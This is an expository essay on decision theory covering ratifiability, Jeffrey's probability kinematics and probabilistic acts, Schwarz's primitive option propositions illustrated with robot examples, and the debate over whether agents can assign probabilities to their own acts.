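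In the early 1980s, many philosophers also added a ratifiability condition to CDT, because standard CDT can recommend an option that the agent would want to abandon as soon as she had chosen it. In a case Schwarz describes, someone thinks a white box has a 50% chance of containing a million dollars, but by choosing it she would learn that it almost certainly contains one dollar and that a black box contains a thousand. Standard CDT recommends opening the white box. Joyce reports that the idea of ratifiability is also built into the concept of equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by departing from the expected choice.

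Rabinowicz opposes this use of ratifiability too. He once thought that an option's stability gave an agent some reason to choose it, but came to think it gives her none. His view is plausible in the nice demon case, where both options are stable and the agent still has to decide how much to value the evidence each provides.

### Jeffrey's last view

Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb problems, and in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), he argued that they aren't really decision problems. As Joyce summarises the argument, an agent in a Newcomb problem has so much evidence about how her acts are correlated with the state of the world that she can't properly regard her choices as causing the outcomes. In a real decision, according to Jeffrey, the probabilities of the outcomes conditional on an agent's acts stay constant while she deliberates.

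Jeffrey's example in *Decision* is based on a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher that a gene might both incline people to smoke and, separately, cause cancer. A smoker has a credence of 0.3 that she has the gene. With it, she has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. Without it, these chances are 0.5 and 0.01. Her probability of cancer is then about 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits, and on the values Jeffrey assigns to the outcomes, quitting has the higher expected value by 1.8. But if she knew whether she had the gene, continuing would have the higher expected value, by 4.2 if she had it and 4.96 if she didn't.

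He doesn't conclude that she should choose to continue. If she believes the story, she believes that her genes have already fixed her probability of continuing at 0.9 or 0.5. She can't bring either probability close to 1 by deliberating, so neither continuing nor quitting is an option for her. She may hope that she will continue, but she can't find out which genes she has by making a decision.

Jeffrey's last defence of EDT is therefore a claim about options, and it treats the two button cases differently. With the twitch gene, the agent's credence that she carries the gene, given that she decides to press, stays at 0.5 however sure she becomes that she will decide to press, so deciding to press passes his test. Pressing fails it, because her credence that she carries the gene, given that she presses, falls from 0.583 to 0.5 as she becomes certain that she will decide to press.

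In the decision gene case, even decisions fail as options. Suppose the agent keeps believing that carriers decide to press with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. She can then become more confident that she will press only by becoming more confident that she is a carrier. Even if she were certain that she is a carrier, her credence that she will press would be only 0.8, and the probability that she is a carrier given that she presses would have risen from 0.8 to 1. On Jeffrey's last view, she has no decision to make, and EDT's advice against pressing doesn't count against the theory.

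Joyce rejects Jeffrey's claim about deliberation and still thinks that Newcomb problems cause trouble for Jeffrey's theory. The claim is easier to accept about smoking than about pressing a button, because people often resolve to quit smoking and then don't. Jeffrey found Nozick's puzzle bizarre partly because you surely can take either one box or both. The agent with the decision gene is physically able to press the button, and would press it if she decided to. She can press it or leave it alone, in the modest sense of "can" that Schwarz applies to a hiker at a junction.

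## What did Jeffrey mean by describing acts as shifts in probability?

Jeffrey's smoker can't raise the probability that she will continue smoking above 0.9, and he concludes that continuing isn't an option for her. But people often choose to do things without being sure they will succeed. Someone who decides to shoot at a distant target may think he has only a 70% chance of hitting it, but he has still made a choice. For cases like this, Jeffrey proposes describing an act by how it changes the probabilities of several propositions, none of which has to become certain. He calls this a probabilistic act.

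Jeffrey's proposal is nearly as old as his account of acts as propositions. Schwarz finds it in chapter 11 of the 1965 edition of *The Logic of Decision* and again in "Probable Knowledge" (1968). In the book's current edition, that chapter is called "Probability Kinematics" and the relevant section "Probabilistic Acts; Trying". Jeffrey kept the proposal in 1983, when he added the requirement that choices be ratifiable, and returned to it in "Decision", a chapter of an online text (Jeffrey 1999). Schwarz describes the proposal as largely forgotten, although Jeffrey modelled it on a theory of learning that many philosophers now use.

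### Seeing a colour by candlelight

The usual rule for learning is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, when evidence raises the agent's probability for a proposition E to 1, her new credence in any other proposition is her old credence in it given E. For example, if she learns for certain that a die came up even, her credence that it came up six rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

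Jeffrey thought that experience often makes nothing certain. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks a piece of cloth is equally likely to be green or blue. He looks at it by candlelight and it looks greenish, so his credences become 0.8 for green and 0.2 for blue. He can't conditionalize on "the cloth is green", because he isn't sure that it is.

Perhaps the shopkeeper has become certain that the cloth looks greenish. Schwarz gives two reasons to doubt that this helps: people can be unsure how things look to them, and ordinary descriptions of appearances are too unspecific. A slightly different look would have left the shopkeeper with slightly different credences, and he has no words for the difference. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey considers conditioning on the conjunction of everything that has just become certain, but replies that we often can't formulate a sentence to condition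 on.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey gives an example from his own life. He and his wife were on Broadway when they saw a man who might have been David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. Police and cameramen were nearby, and the couple knew an election was coming. They smiled tentatively, he shook their hands, somebody gave them Dinkins badges, and by the end they had no doubt who he was. But Jeffrey couldn't have listed the sensations that convinced him. Even what he could describe was uncertain, since the people in uniform and the man with the moustache might all have been actors.

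Probability kinematics is Jeffrey's rule for learning of this kind. Let P be the agent's old credences, Q her new ones, and B any member of a partition whose probabilities the experience has changed directly. Her new credence in any other proposition A is then

Q(A) = sum over members B of Q(B) × P(A | B)

Suppose the shopkeeper's credence that the cloth will sell today is 0.6 if it is green and 0.1 if it is blue. Before he looked, his credence that it would sell was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Now it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If he had become certain that the cloth was green, the rule would have given 0.6, the same as conditionalization.

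The rule uses the old conditional credences P(A | B), so it is correct only if the experience does not change them. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. He took the word "kinematics" from the study of machines, where engineers often treat rods and gears as perfectly stiff and study only how movement passes from one part to another. He adds that the assumption holds only within rough limits, as a bridge stays stiff only up to a certain load.

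Rigidity fails if the experience also changes the agent's relative credences within a member of the partition. Suppose that green cloth comes in a bright shade, which has a 0.9 chance of selling, and a dull shade, which has a 0.3 chance. The shopkeeper first thought these shades equally likely, which is why he gave green cloth a 0.6 chance of selling. But after seeing the cloth by candlelight, he gives a probability of 0.8 to its being dull if it is green. Green cloth then has only a 0.42 chance of selling, and his credence that this piece will sell should be about 0.36, not 0.5. He can still use the rule if he starts with a finer partition of bright green, dull green and blue, with new probabilities of 0.16, 0.64 and 0.2.

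### Acts that make nothing certain

Jeffrey thought that action could be like this too. In a passage that Herrmann quotes from page 177 of the 1983 edition, Jeffrey considers an agent whose act we have to describe as "changing the probabilities of two or more propositions", because we can't describe it simply as making some proposition true. The agent starts with one set of probabilities for the members of a partition, and deciding to perform the act replaces it with another.

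Jeffrey defines trying as the simplest case, where the partition contains only a good proposition B and its negation. For example, a marksman who tries to hit a target might raise his probability of a hit to 0.7 and lower that of a miss to 0.3. If deciding to perform the act would bring the probability of B very close to 1, Jeffrey says we may say the agent believes it is in his power to make B happen.

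The two accounts of acts are connected because a probabilistic act is hard to distinguish from making a proposition true when failure is improbable enough to ignore. Jeffrey comes close to saying this in *Decision*, where he calls talk of acts as options "shorthand" for talk of choices that give those acts probabilities near 1.

Unlike Pollock's analysis of trying, Jeffrey's doesn't mention plans or anything that happens inside the agent. This makes it narrower than the everyday notion. If you push as hard as you can against a wall that you are certain won't fall, pushing doesn't make its fall any more probable, so in Jeffrey's sense you aren't trying to knock it over. But his analysis deals neatly with the darts player who is most likely to hit the bullseye when she tries to miss it. Her throw makes a hit more probable, so it counts only as an attempt to hit.

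"Probable Knowledge" gives the example of an experienced marksman who controls his aim far more finely than he can describe it, which makes it hard to find enough propositions to serve as his options. Schwarz rejects the reply that the marksman chooses only to shoot at the target and his body does the rest. He argues that the marksman has reasons for pointing the rifle one way and not another, including his goals and what he knows about the wind.

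Jeffrey can distinguish many of the marksman's ways of shooting by their chances of success. Suppose one stance gives the marksman a 0.7 chance of a hit and another gives him 0.4. He may have no description of either stance, but shifting the probability of a hit to 0.7 is different from shifting it to 0.4. He can choose between the stances without becoming certain of anything about his joints.

Some stances remain indistinguishable. If aiming a little too far left and aiming a little too far right both give the shooter a 0.6 chance of a hit, they produce the same shift in the probability of a hit. This doesn't matter for ranking his options if he cares only about hitting the target. But he has to aim one way or the other, and "make a hit 60% probable" doesn't specify which.

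### What a shift is worth

To compare probabilistic acts, we need to know how good each would be. A natural measure is how good the agent would expect the world to be once her credences had shifted from P to Q. That is the average of the values of the members of the partition, weighted by their new probabilities, where each value is also calculated with the new credences. If rigidity holds, the credences within each member haven't changed, so neither has its desirability. We can therefore use the old desirabilities:

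value of the shift = sum over members B of Q(B) × V(B)

If one member of the partition becomes certain, the value of the shift is that member's desirability, as in Jeffrey's original theory.

Suppose the marksman values a hit at 10, a miss at −2 and not shooting at 0, and hits the target 70% of the time when he shoots. Deciding to shoot shifts the probabilities of a hit, a miss and no shot to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

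Value of shooting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0 × 0 = 6.4

This is better than not shooting. With the stance that gives him a 0.4 chance, shooting would be worth only 4 − 1.2 = 2.8.

Now suppose we use the partition in Jeffrey's definition of trying, which contains only "hit" and "no hit". "No hit" covers both missing and not shooting, so its desirability depends on how likely the marksman thought he was to shoot. If this probability was 0.5, his old credences were 0.35 for a hit, 0.15 for a miss and 0.5 for no shot.

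V(no hit) = (0.15 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0) / 0.65 = about −0.46

Value of shooting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−0.46) = about 6.86

The correct answer is 6.4. The second calculation is wrong because rigidity fails. Before he decided, the probability that he had missed, given that he didn't hit, was 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. Once he has decided to shoot, it is 1, because the only way not to hit the target is to miss it. So the second calculation treats most failures to hit as cases in which he never fired.

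The error of 0.46 doesn't change the decision here, but an error like it could if the values were different. Suppose a miss might injure somebody and is worth −30. With the three-member partition, shooting is worth 7 − 9 = −2, so he should leave the rifle alone. With "hit" and "no hit", the calculation gives about 4.9, which favors shooting. The size of the error also depends on how likely he thought he was to shoot. If he had been almost sure that he would, "no hit" would almost certainly have meant a miss, and the two partitions would have given nearly the same value.

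Herrmann points out that Jeffrey never discusses rigidity for acts in *The Logic of Decision*. This is a serious omission, since a definition of trying with only two propositions invites exactly this mistake. It also removes an advantage of his original theory, in which the desirability of an act is the same however we divide the outcomes. To value a shift, we have to divide them finely enough that the decision can't affect the value of any member. Full rigidity is more than we need, because the formula stays correct as long as the desirabilities of the members stay the same. (Herrmann builds a condition like this into one version of his test for partial control.)

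In the example of the possibly paralysed arm, a good partition has to separate paralysis from leaving a healthy arm down. If the partition is just "I raise my arm" and "I don't", trying to raise it is worth about −1.2 and not trying about −19.8, which would mean the agent should try. This repeats the mistake of treating the movement as a way to get good news about her health. If the partition separates the two cases, the probability of paralysis stays at 0.01 whatever she decides. Trying is then worth about −11 and not trying is worth −10, the same values as when attempts were the options. So she should not try to raise her arm, and we can reach that answer without counting an attempt as a proposition.

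Shifts can also represent Pollock's policies of trying to do something if one can. He valued one such policy at $15, but the closest ordinary proposition had a value of about $13.30. As a shift, the policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to trying (worth $20), 0.5 to being unable to try (worth $10), and 0 to being able to try but not trying. Its value is then $15, as Pollock wanted.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes something similar, which he calls a mixed option. An agent who chooses a mixed option plans to do one thing if some condition holds and another if it doesn't. Her choice brings the probability of each act, given its condition, close to 1, but she still has to find out whether the condition holds. Jeffrey says "close to" because she may be mistaken about the condition, bungle the act, or change her mind. A walker who decides to take her umbrella if it is raining at eight has chosen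 a mixed option, and her choice doesn't make rain any more probable.

### Where do the new probabilities come from?

A shift isn't a proposition, so treating it as an option means giving up part of Jeffrey's theory. EDT's usual formula uses probabilities conditional on the option, but an agent can't suppose a shift true or have a credence in it. She can't apply the usual test for ratifiability either, since it requires her to suppose that she has chosen the option. Jeffrey also wanted acts to be among the facts about the world, so that yesterday's forecast could include today's choice, and a list of new probabilities isn't a fact of that kind.

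Schwarz considers the need for a new definition of expected utility a drawback, but he thinks there is a more basic problem. Before an agent can compare shifts, something has to determine which ones are available to her. The formula assigns 6.4 to the shift the marksman can achieve, but it also assigns about 9.9 to a shift that gives a hit a probability of 0.99. The marksman can't achieve that second shift, so treating it as an option would be like letting the walker choose to leave her umbrella at home and stay dry.

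The available probabilities depend on what the agent believes. If the marksman learns that his sights are bent, the same stance may give him a 0.3 chance of a hit instead of 0.7, so we can't treat "hit with probability 0.7" as a fixed option. Schwarz makes the same point with a robot whose chance of moving left depends on how slippery it thinks the floor is. We need to explain how the marksman's beliefs about the sights, the wind and his own skill determine the new probability, and Jeffrey's account of probabilistic acts doesn't do this.

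Philosophers have raised a similar problem about probability kinematics, because Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities of green and blue as given. But the problem is worse for action. The shopkeeper can look at the cloth and find that his credences have changed, even if he can't explain how the candlelight changed them. The marksman chooses by comparing the possible shifts, so he has to know what each one would be before he makes it.

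The missing explanation also matters to the dispute between EDT and CDT. In the decision gene case, suppose the partition contains the four combinations of having or lacking the gene and pressing or not pressing. If deciding leaves the probability of the gene at 0.5, the shifts have the values that CDT gives, and pressing is better. If deciding to press raises that probability to 0.8 and deciding not to press lowers it to 0.2, the shifts have the values that EDT gives, and not pressing is better. The formula for the value of a shift is the same in both cases, so the disagreement is only about the new probabilities.

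In *Decision*, a later work, Jeffrey adds the restriction that an agent who thinks she faces a decision expects any changes in her other probabilities during deliberation to come from changes in the probabilities of her options. This is why he denies that the smoker has a choice, even though her genes commit her to definite odds of continuing. So even Jeffrey doesn't think that a set of probabilities for acts is enough to make an option. But his restriction only excludes some candidates, and the marksman can't use it to work out whether his chance of a hit is 0.7 or 0.3.

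### Adding a proposition

One reply is that we can get the same shift by conditioning if we add a proposition to the ones the agent already has credences in. Call it X, and suppose that the marksman's credences given X are 0.7 for a hit, 0.3 for a miss and 0 for no shot. When he chooses, he becomes certain of X, and his credences shift to these values.

This has exactly the same effect as the shift if the partition screens off X from everything else. In other words, once we know whether the marksman hit, missed or didn't shoot, X must tell us nothing more:

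P(A | B and X) = P(A | B)

The probability of any A given X is then the sum of P(B | X) × P(A | B), which is Jeffrey's rule with P(B | X) as the new probabilities. Likewise, V(X) is the sum of P(B | X) × V(B), or 6.4. Schwarz explains in a footnote that if the partition doesn't screen off X, it is the wrong partition, and X corresponds to a different gamble. "Hit" and "no hit" don't screen off X, because given X, someone who didn't hit the target fired and missed.

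We can construct such a proposition for the shopkeeper too. Let X have a probability of 0.8 if the cloth is green and 0.2 if it is blue. He first thought the colours equally likely, so the probability of X is 0.5, and the probability of green given X is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If X bears on whether the cloth will sell only through the cloth's colour, conditioning on X gives him his new credences.

The reply answers the complaint that EDT's formula no longer applies, since the marksman can now compare V(X) with the desirabilities of other propositions. He can also divide the outcomes as he likes again. If he uses "hit" and "no hit", the ordinary formula uses the value of "no hit and X", which is −2, and he gets 6.4 again. The reply also explains where the new probabilities come from, since they are his credences conditional on X. If he learns that his sights are bent, P(hit | X) falls, and so does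 the value of X.

But this makes the option a proposition after all. The marksman chooses X, and the shift describes how choosing X would change his credences. He also becomes certain of X, although Jeffrey introduced probabilistic acts so that agents wouldn't have to become certain of anything.

The reply requires the marksman to have had a credence about what he would choose, which is a further problem if we want to keep Jeffrey's rule exactly as it was. To evaluate a shift under that rule, he needs only the new probabilities and the desirabilities of hitting, missing and not shooting, with no earlier opinion about whether he would shoot. But to condition on X in the ordinary way, he must already have given it a probability above zero, and his other credences limit that probability. If his credence in a hit was 0.35, and it is 0.7 given X, his credence in X can't have been more than 0.5.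 Some philosophers think a deliberating agent can't have credences about what he will choose.

It is also unclear what X means. If the marksman could shoot in only one way, X could just be "I shoot", and Jeffrey's original theory would have given 6.4 without shifts. But he has two stances, so he needs one proposition that gives a hit a probability of 0.7 and another that gives it 0.4. "I shoot" is neither of these. If he thinks he is equally likely to use either stance, "I shoot" is worth 4.6, the average of 6.4 and 2.8, and choosing it would not make him more likely to use the better one.

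The marksman can't choose the proposition "I hold the rifle at such and such an angle" either, because he doesn't know the angle and wouldn't learn it by deciding. Someone who knew more about his body might be able to describe each stance accurately, but the marksman couldn't use that description to choose. For perception, Jeffrey could allow that a suitable proposition exists in the mathematics while denying that the shopkeeper can express it. Saying the same about action means allowing that an agent can choose a proposition without being able to say what it describes, and Schwarz goes further by proposing that it describes nothing.

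## Can an option be a proposition that describes nothing?

The marksman chooses between ways of holding his rifle that he can't describe. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz argues that every choice is a little like this. An ordinary description specific enough to single out one option will usually include something the agent can't be certain of just by deciding. He therefore adds new elements to the agent's probability space, which he calls primitive option propositions, and makes these her options. Each one stands for a decision without describing it or anything else.

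### Control states and their labels

Schwarz assumes that when an agent makes a choice, her beliefs and desires produce an inner state, which he calls a control state, that steers what she does. In a simple robot, it could be an electrical signal from the decision module to the wheels. In a person, it could lead to a movement, a change of attention, or a commitment to go to Paris in the summer. Schwarz also calls these states decisions, but he defines them by their role in producing behaviour. The agent need not be aware of them, and they need not have a content such as "I'll turn left".

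Each control state X has its own element X* in the agent's probability space. If deliberation selects X*, the agent becomes certain of X* and a reliable mechanism brings about X. Nothing else connects X* to X. X* is not a physical description of X, since people who decide to raise an arm don't learn from doing so which of their nerves are firing.

Suppose a robot has two commands, L and R, which normally move it left and right. It distinguishes six possible worlds, in which the floor is dry or slippery and the robot moves left, moves right or stays put. We add its options by pairing each world with each command, which gives twelve possibilities. "The floor is slippery" is now the set of pairs whose world has a slippery floor, and L* is the set of pairs that contain L. All six worlds appear in L*, so L* describes nothing in the sense that the robot can become certain of it without ruling out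 any world.

L* is logically independent of the ordinary propositions, but it has to be connected to them by probability, or the robot would have no reason to prefer one command to another. In Schwarz's example, the robot at first has a 0.8 chance of moving left if it gives the command L. We get this figure if we suppose that its credence that the floor is slippery is 0.4 whichever command it chooses, and that L always works on a dry floor but only half the time on a slippery one.

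| Given L* | Moves left | Stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.6 | 0 |
| Slippery floor | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose also that moving left is worth 10, staying put −2 and moving right 6, and that R always works.

V(L*) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6

V(R*) = 6

So the robot should choose L*. If it then learns that the floor is slippery, its probability of moving left given L* falls to 0.5 and V(L*) falls to 4, so it should choose R*. It has the same two options as before, and only their values have changed.

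A programmer could instead define one of the robot's options as "move left with probability P(dry) + 0.5 × P(slippery)". Schwarz rejects a rule of this kind as too inflexible, because the robot should be able to find out for itself when the command works. Suppose it thinks its wheels are equally likely to have a 0.75 or a 0.25 chance of gripping a slippery floor. It chooses L* on a slippery floor and observes that it has moved left. Its credence in the better grip rises to 0.75, so its probability of success next time is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

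The robot can learn this because it is certain which option it chose. Schwarz adds that the options probably need dates, so that what followed L* today can be evidence about what will follow L* tomorrow. In a later paper, *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz suggests that an agent could start by choosing commands at random and watching what happens.

### Recovering Jeffrey's shifts

If we ignore L* and R* and look only at the robot's credences about the world, its choice looks like one of Jeffrey's probabilistic acts. If the robot was equally likely to choose either command, its credences were 0.4 for moving left, 0.1 for staying put and 0.5 for moving right. Choosing L* shifts them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Jeffrey couldn't explain where such numbers came from, but here they are the robot's probabilities given L*, so it can work them out before it chooses.

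Conditioning on L* has the same effect as Jeffrey's rule here, because the partition screens off L*. The floor has a 0.25 chance of being slippery if the robot moves left and is certainly slippery if it stays put, so Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 that the floor is slippery. This is correct, because choosing a command gives the robot no evidence about the floor.

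Suppose the robot also has a third command, which makes it wait, and is as likely to choose this as L. Staying put no longer shows that the floor is slippery, because the robot may have waited. The probability of a slippery floor given that the robot stays put is now 0.5, so the same shift gives a slippery floor a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Conditioning on L* still gives 0.4. To get 0.4 from Jeffrey's rule, we have to divide the worlds by the floor as well as by the movement. Schwarz (2018) points out in *Imaginary Foundations* that some partition always works if there are finitely many worlds, since we can use the individual worlds.

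### The same problem in perception

The proposal about options is modelled on *Imaginary Foundations*, which is about what experience teaches us. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap asked Jeffrey in their 1957 correspondence how an experience and a person's existing beliefs together determine the new probabilities that Jeffrey's rule requires, but Jeffrey never gave an answer.

Schwarz answers by giving each sensory signal its own element in the probability space. Suppose a robot looks at a tablecloth in poor light and thinks the cloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The robot gives the signal it is about to receive a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if the cloth is either red or blue. Conditioning on the signal's element raises the robot's credence in green to 1/2 and lowers its credence in red and blue to 1/4 each.

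If the robot takes a second look from the same place, its beliefs should hardly change, because it expected to receive the same signal again whatever the cloth's colour. If it treated the second look as independent evidence, its credence in green would rise to 2/3. But a robot that assigns probabilities only to the cloth's colours would have no record of the first signal, so it could not tell the second look from independent evidence.

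Schwarz also thinks that elements like these could explain why experiences seem to tell us something beyond the physical facts. If so, one might expect choices to seem non-physical too. In *Newly published*, a blog post announcing the paper on options, Schwarz wonders why choices seem so much less puzzling than experiences. A reader replied that perhaps they don't, and that the puzzle about choices is the old problem of free will.

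### Certainty, coverage and ability

The proposal satisfies Deliberational Certainty by construction, because the agent becomes certain of X* when she chooses it, without having to be certain of anything about the world. In the example of the possibly paralysed arm, the element for the command that normally raises the arm is compatible with paralysis, so choosing it needn't be good news about her health.

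Cover and Maximality are also easy to satisfy. Every control state has an element, so if some decision would make a proposition true, there is an option whose choice would make it true. The marksman has thousands of ways of aiming and therefore thousands of options, none of which he needs to describe. The elements exclude one another by stipulation, and none of them entails another.

But this proposal only works if we already know what the control states are. When people move their limbs, a hierarchy of control systems seems to be involved, and Schwarz deliberately ignores this complication. His later paper describes a diner who chooses pasta over pizza and leaves his choice of words and tongue movements to lower-level systems. The proposal doesn't specify whether the diner's options are meals or tongue movements. It replaces the question of which propositions are options with a question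 about how the agent works, which may be easier to investigate but still needs an answer.

Schwarz satisfies Ability partly by stipulation and partly by excluding cases. He stipulates that every option corresponds to a control state that the agent has. But a demon could prevent her from entering that state on a particular occasion, and the option would still be in her probability space. He excludes such cases, which he admits may be counterexamples, by considering only agents with full control over their decisions.

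### The suspected demon

In a footnote, Schwarz says that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect a demon, and this exclusion worries him more. One such agent is the one at the junction, who had a credence of 0.2 that a demon would strike her down if she was about to decide to turn left. EDT's evaluation did not reflect the danger because supposing that she decides to turn left rules out the demon.

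Primitive options seem to solve the problem. L* is logically independent of the demon, so the mathematics allows the agent to give a probability of 0.2 to being struck down given L*. L* then scores −12 instead of 10, so she should turn right, which is worth 8.

However, it is unclear what this 0.2 would mean. In *Objects of Choice*, choosing L* is bringing about the control state L. If the demon strikes before L occurs, the agent never chooses L*, so 0.2 can't be the probability that she is struck down given that she chooses it. The number makes sense only if she can choose L* without L following. Schwarz later allows for something like this, since his robot may choose a command but fail to send the signal because its battery is low. If a choice can fail in this way, a demon who cuts the wire after the choice is no harder to deal with than a slippery floor.

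Schwarz replies that it isn't clear what an agent should do about the demon who acts before the choice. If we say she should try to choose L* and allow that she might fail, then trying to choose L* becomes her option, and she could suspect a demon of blocking that too. He concludes that an agent has little use for doubts about which commands are available, and might be designed never to have them.

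This is a sensible way to design a robot, but it doesn't help the agent at the junction. She would gain only 2 by turning left instead of right, and she thinks deciding to do so carries a one in five chance of disaster. She should obviously turn right, and a theory that excludes her case can't explain why.

### Probabilities for something without content

Schwarz is willing to give up the word "proposition" if someone objects that philosophers can't just invent propositions when they need them. He thinks the arguments for treating options as propositions show only that options must have probabilities. He also suggests reserving "credence" for probabilities about ways the world might be. In his work on perception, he explains that the additional probabilities record how the agent's beliefs would change in response to a signal. Similarly, P(A | L*) can record what the robot's credence in A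 would be if it chose L*.

This explains the conditional probabilities better than it explains the probability of L* itself. If the robot has a credence of 0.4 that the floor is slippery, we can check the floor to see how accurate that credence was. There is nothing to check for L*, because no fact about the world makes it true. We could say that L* is true if the robot sends the signal L, and Schwarz considers the corresponding view about perception. But he doesn't want to credit a robot with sophisticated beliefs about its own electronics. He points out that if we replaced its light sensors with ones that produce different signals, we might only need to change which signal goes with which element, leaving its stored information as it was.

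I don't find this decisive, since an element could refer to whatever signal currently triggers it. But the dispute doesn't affect what the robot should do. Given the values of the outcomes, V(L*) depends only on the probabilities conditional on L*, whether or not L* has a truth value.

### Using ordinary decision tables

Nobody could give advice by telling a person to choose X*. Schwarz thinks we can nearly always keep using ordinary descriptions, because decision tables are already simplifications. A table for someone at a junction lists turning left and turning right, but leaves out sitting down to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

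For the person at the shrub, "eat a berry" is usually good enough. It covers many ways of picking a berry, but they all have about the same value. It also rules out the possibility that her arm has stopped working, but including that possibility wouldn't normally change the advice. With the earlier numbers, eating a berry was worth −33.5 and leaving the shrub alone was worth 0. If she has a one in a thousand chance of failing to pick a berry, and failure has no other effect, the first figure becomes about −33.47. Where failure matters more, Schwarz recommends describing the options as decisions, and sometimes in more detail.

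Schwarz later gives a similar account of everyday talk about trying. If we tell someone that he should try to lift his arm, we mean roughly that he should choose whichever command he expects to lift it. On this view, we use "try" to point to an option that only he can represent directly, not to name a special kind of act.

Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices can't use primitive options in place of Savage's functions from states to outcomes. Someone may say "yes" when offered cake and "no" when offered a saucer of mud, so she has no stable preference between the commands for saying "yes" and "no". But economists also need to know which function represents a given act, and Schwarz thinks his proposal could help with this. If the agent is certain what choosing X* would lead to in each state, the function assigns that result to the state. For example, choosing to eat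 a berry leads to eating a blueberry in one state and a poisonous tutsan berry in another.

### Can such an option be news?

Jeffrey's desirabilities measure how welcome a proposition would be as news, but X* describes nothing, so it can't be good or bad news. EDT's formula still applies with X* as evidence, because the agent can expect good or bad things given X*.

This doesn't resolve the dispute about what an agent should count as evidence. In the decision gene case, let press* be the option that leads to pressing the button. If the agent is certain that she will press exactly when she chooses press*, the probability that she has the gene must be the same given press* as given pressing. Making press* logically independent of the gene doesn't remove the correlation, so EDT still advises against pressing.

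At the end of *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz suggests that his model might explain why many people think agents should treat their choices as interventions from outside the ordinary course of nature. He returns to this with the example of Jack, who can take a bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. Schwarz would design a robot whose database contains the likely effects of each command but nothing about the command's causes, so that the robot never chooses a command because it would prefer the past that goes with it.

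Leaving out the causes isn't enough to treat press* as an intervention, though. A robot that learns what tends to accompany each command could still discover that one of them is correlated with later illness. The agent also has to keep the probability of the gene the same whichever option she chooses, and EDT then recommends the same option as CDT. Schwarz designs the robot this way because the robot can't influence the past, which is also the causal theorist's reason for pressing the button.

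## Can an agent give probabilities to the acts it is choosing between?

Schwarz's options describe nothing, but the agent still gives them probabilities. Jeffrey's formula seems to require a probability for every option. It divides by that probability, so the walker can work out the value of leaving her umbrella at home only if she thinks there is some chance that she will leave it. Yet it seems odd for her to say that she is 50% likely to leave it while she is still deciding and the choice is entirely hers.

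Acts have no probabilities in Savage's theory, because they are functions, which can't be true or false. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that no decision theory should assign probabilities to acts, either explicitly or by implication, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that both are wrong.

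The words "by implication" make Spohn's principle very strong. The walker's credence that she will get wet is 0.05 if she takes the umbrella and 0.4 if she leaves it. Suppose she also has a credence of 0.225 that she will get wet, all things considered. This fixes her credence that she will take the umbrella:

P(take) = [P(wet) − P(wet | leave)] / [P(wet | take) − P(wet | leave)] = (0.225 − 0.4) / (0.05 − 0.4) = 0.5

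If an agent can't have a credence about taking her umbrella, she can't have one about getting wet either. Spohn accepts this and concludes that an agent has unconditional probabilities only for events she considers independent of her acts. Hájek treats it as a reason to doubt the premise. It would mean that if he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no opinion about how likely she is to worry.

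### Do act probabilities have any use?

Spohn's main argument is that these probabilities do no work:

1. How much an agent likes an act depends on what he expects to result from it and how much he likes those results.
2. He chooses the act he likes most, however probable it is.
3. So the probabilities of his acts make no difference to his preferences or choices, and nobody could infer them from either.
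4. A decision model should contain only beliefs and desires that show themselves in preferences and choices.
5. So it should not contain probabilities for acts.

Jeffrey's formula divides by P(A), but P(A) cancels out. If the walker is 50% likely to take the umbrella, the probability that she takes it and gets wet is 0.025, and 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. If she is 90% likely to take it, the calculation is 0.045/0.9, which is also 0.05, so V(take) is 7.5 in both cases.

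The probabilities don't cancel when an option is too broad. The value of "take a train" depended on which train the traveller expected to board, and in the twitch gene case, the value of pressing the button depended on how likely the agent was to decide to press it. In both cases EDT gave bad advice because it used probabilities for things that were up to the agent. Spohn's principle would have ruled out both calculations, which counts in its favour.

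Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines this argument and the one from betting. As Herrmann reports, Rabinowicz denies that act probabilities must be ruled out if they are useless, because they may also be harmless. He also doubts that they are useless, since an agent might sensibly spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to choose.

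In another article from 2002, Joyce grants that an act's probability does nothing to justify the act. But he thinks a theory of decision should explain not only what justifies choices but also why the agent acts as she does, and what it is for her to regard an act as under her control. On his account, she regards an act as under her control if she is certain that deciding to do it would cause her to do it. Both explanations involve credences about her decisions, and an agent who has those also has credences about her acts. According to a similar reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument, but we can block it by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its value, without denying that the agent has such a probability.

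### Betting on one's own acts

Many philosophers connect credences with betting. If 70 cents is your fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Spohn argues that this connection fails for acts:

1. A credence shows itself in the agent's readiness to bet at suitable odds.
2. An agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends only on what she would gain by winning, and not on the odds.
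3. So she has no credence in her own act.

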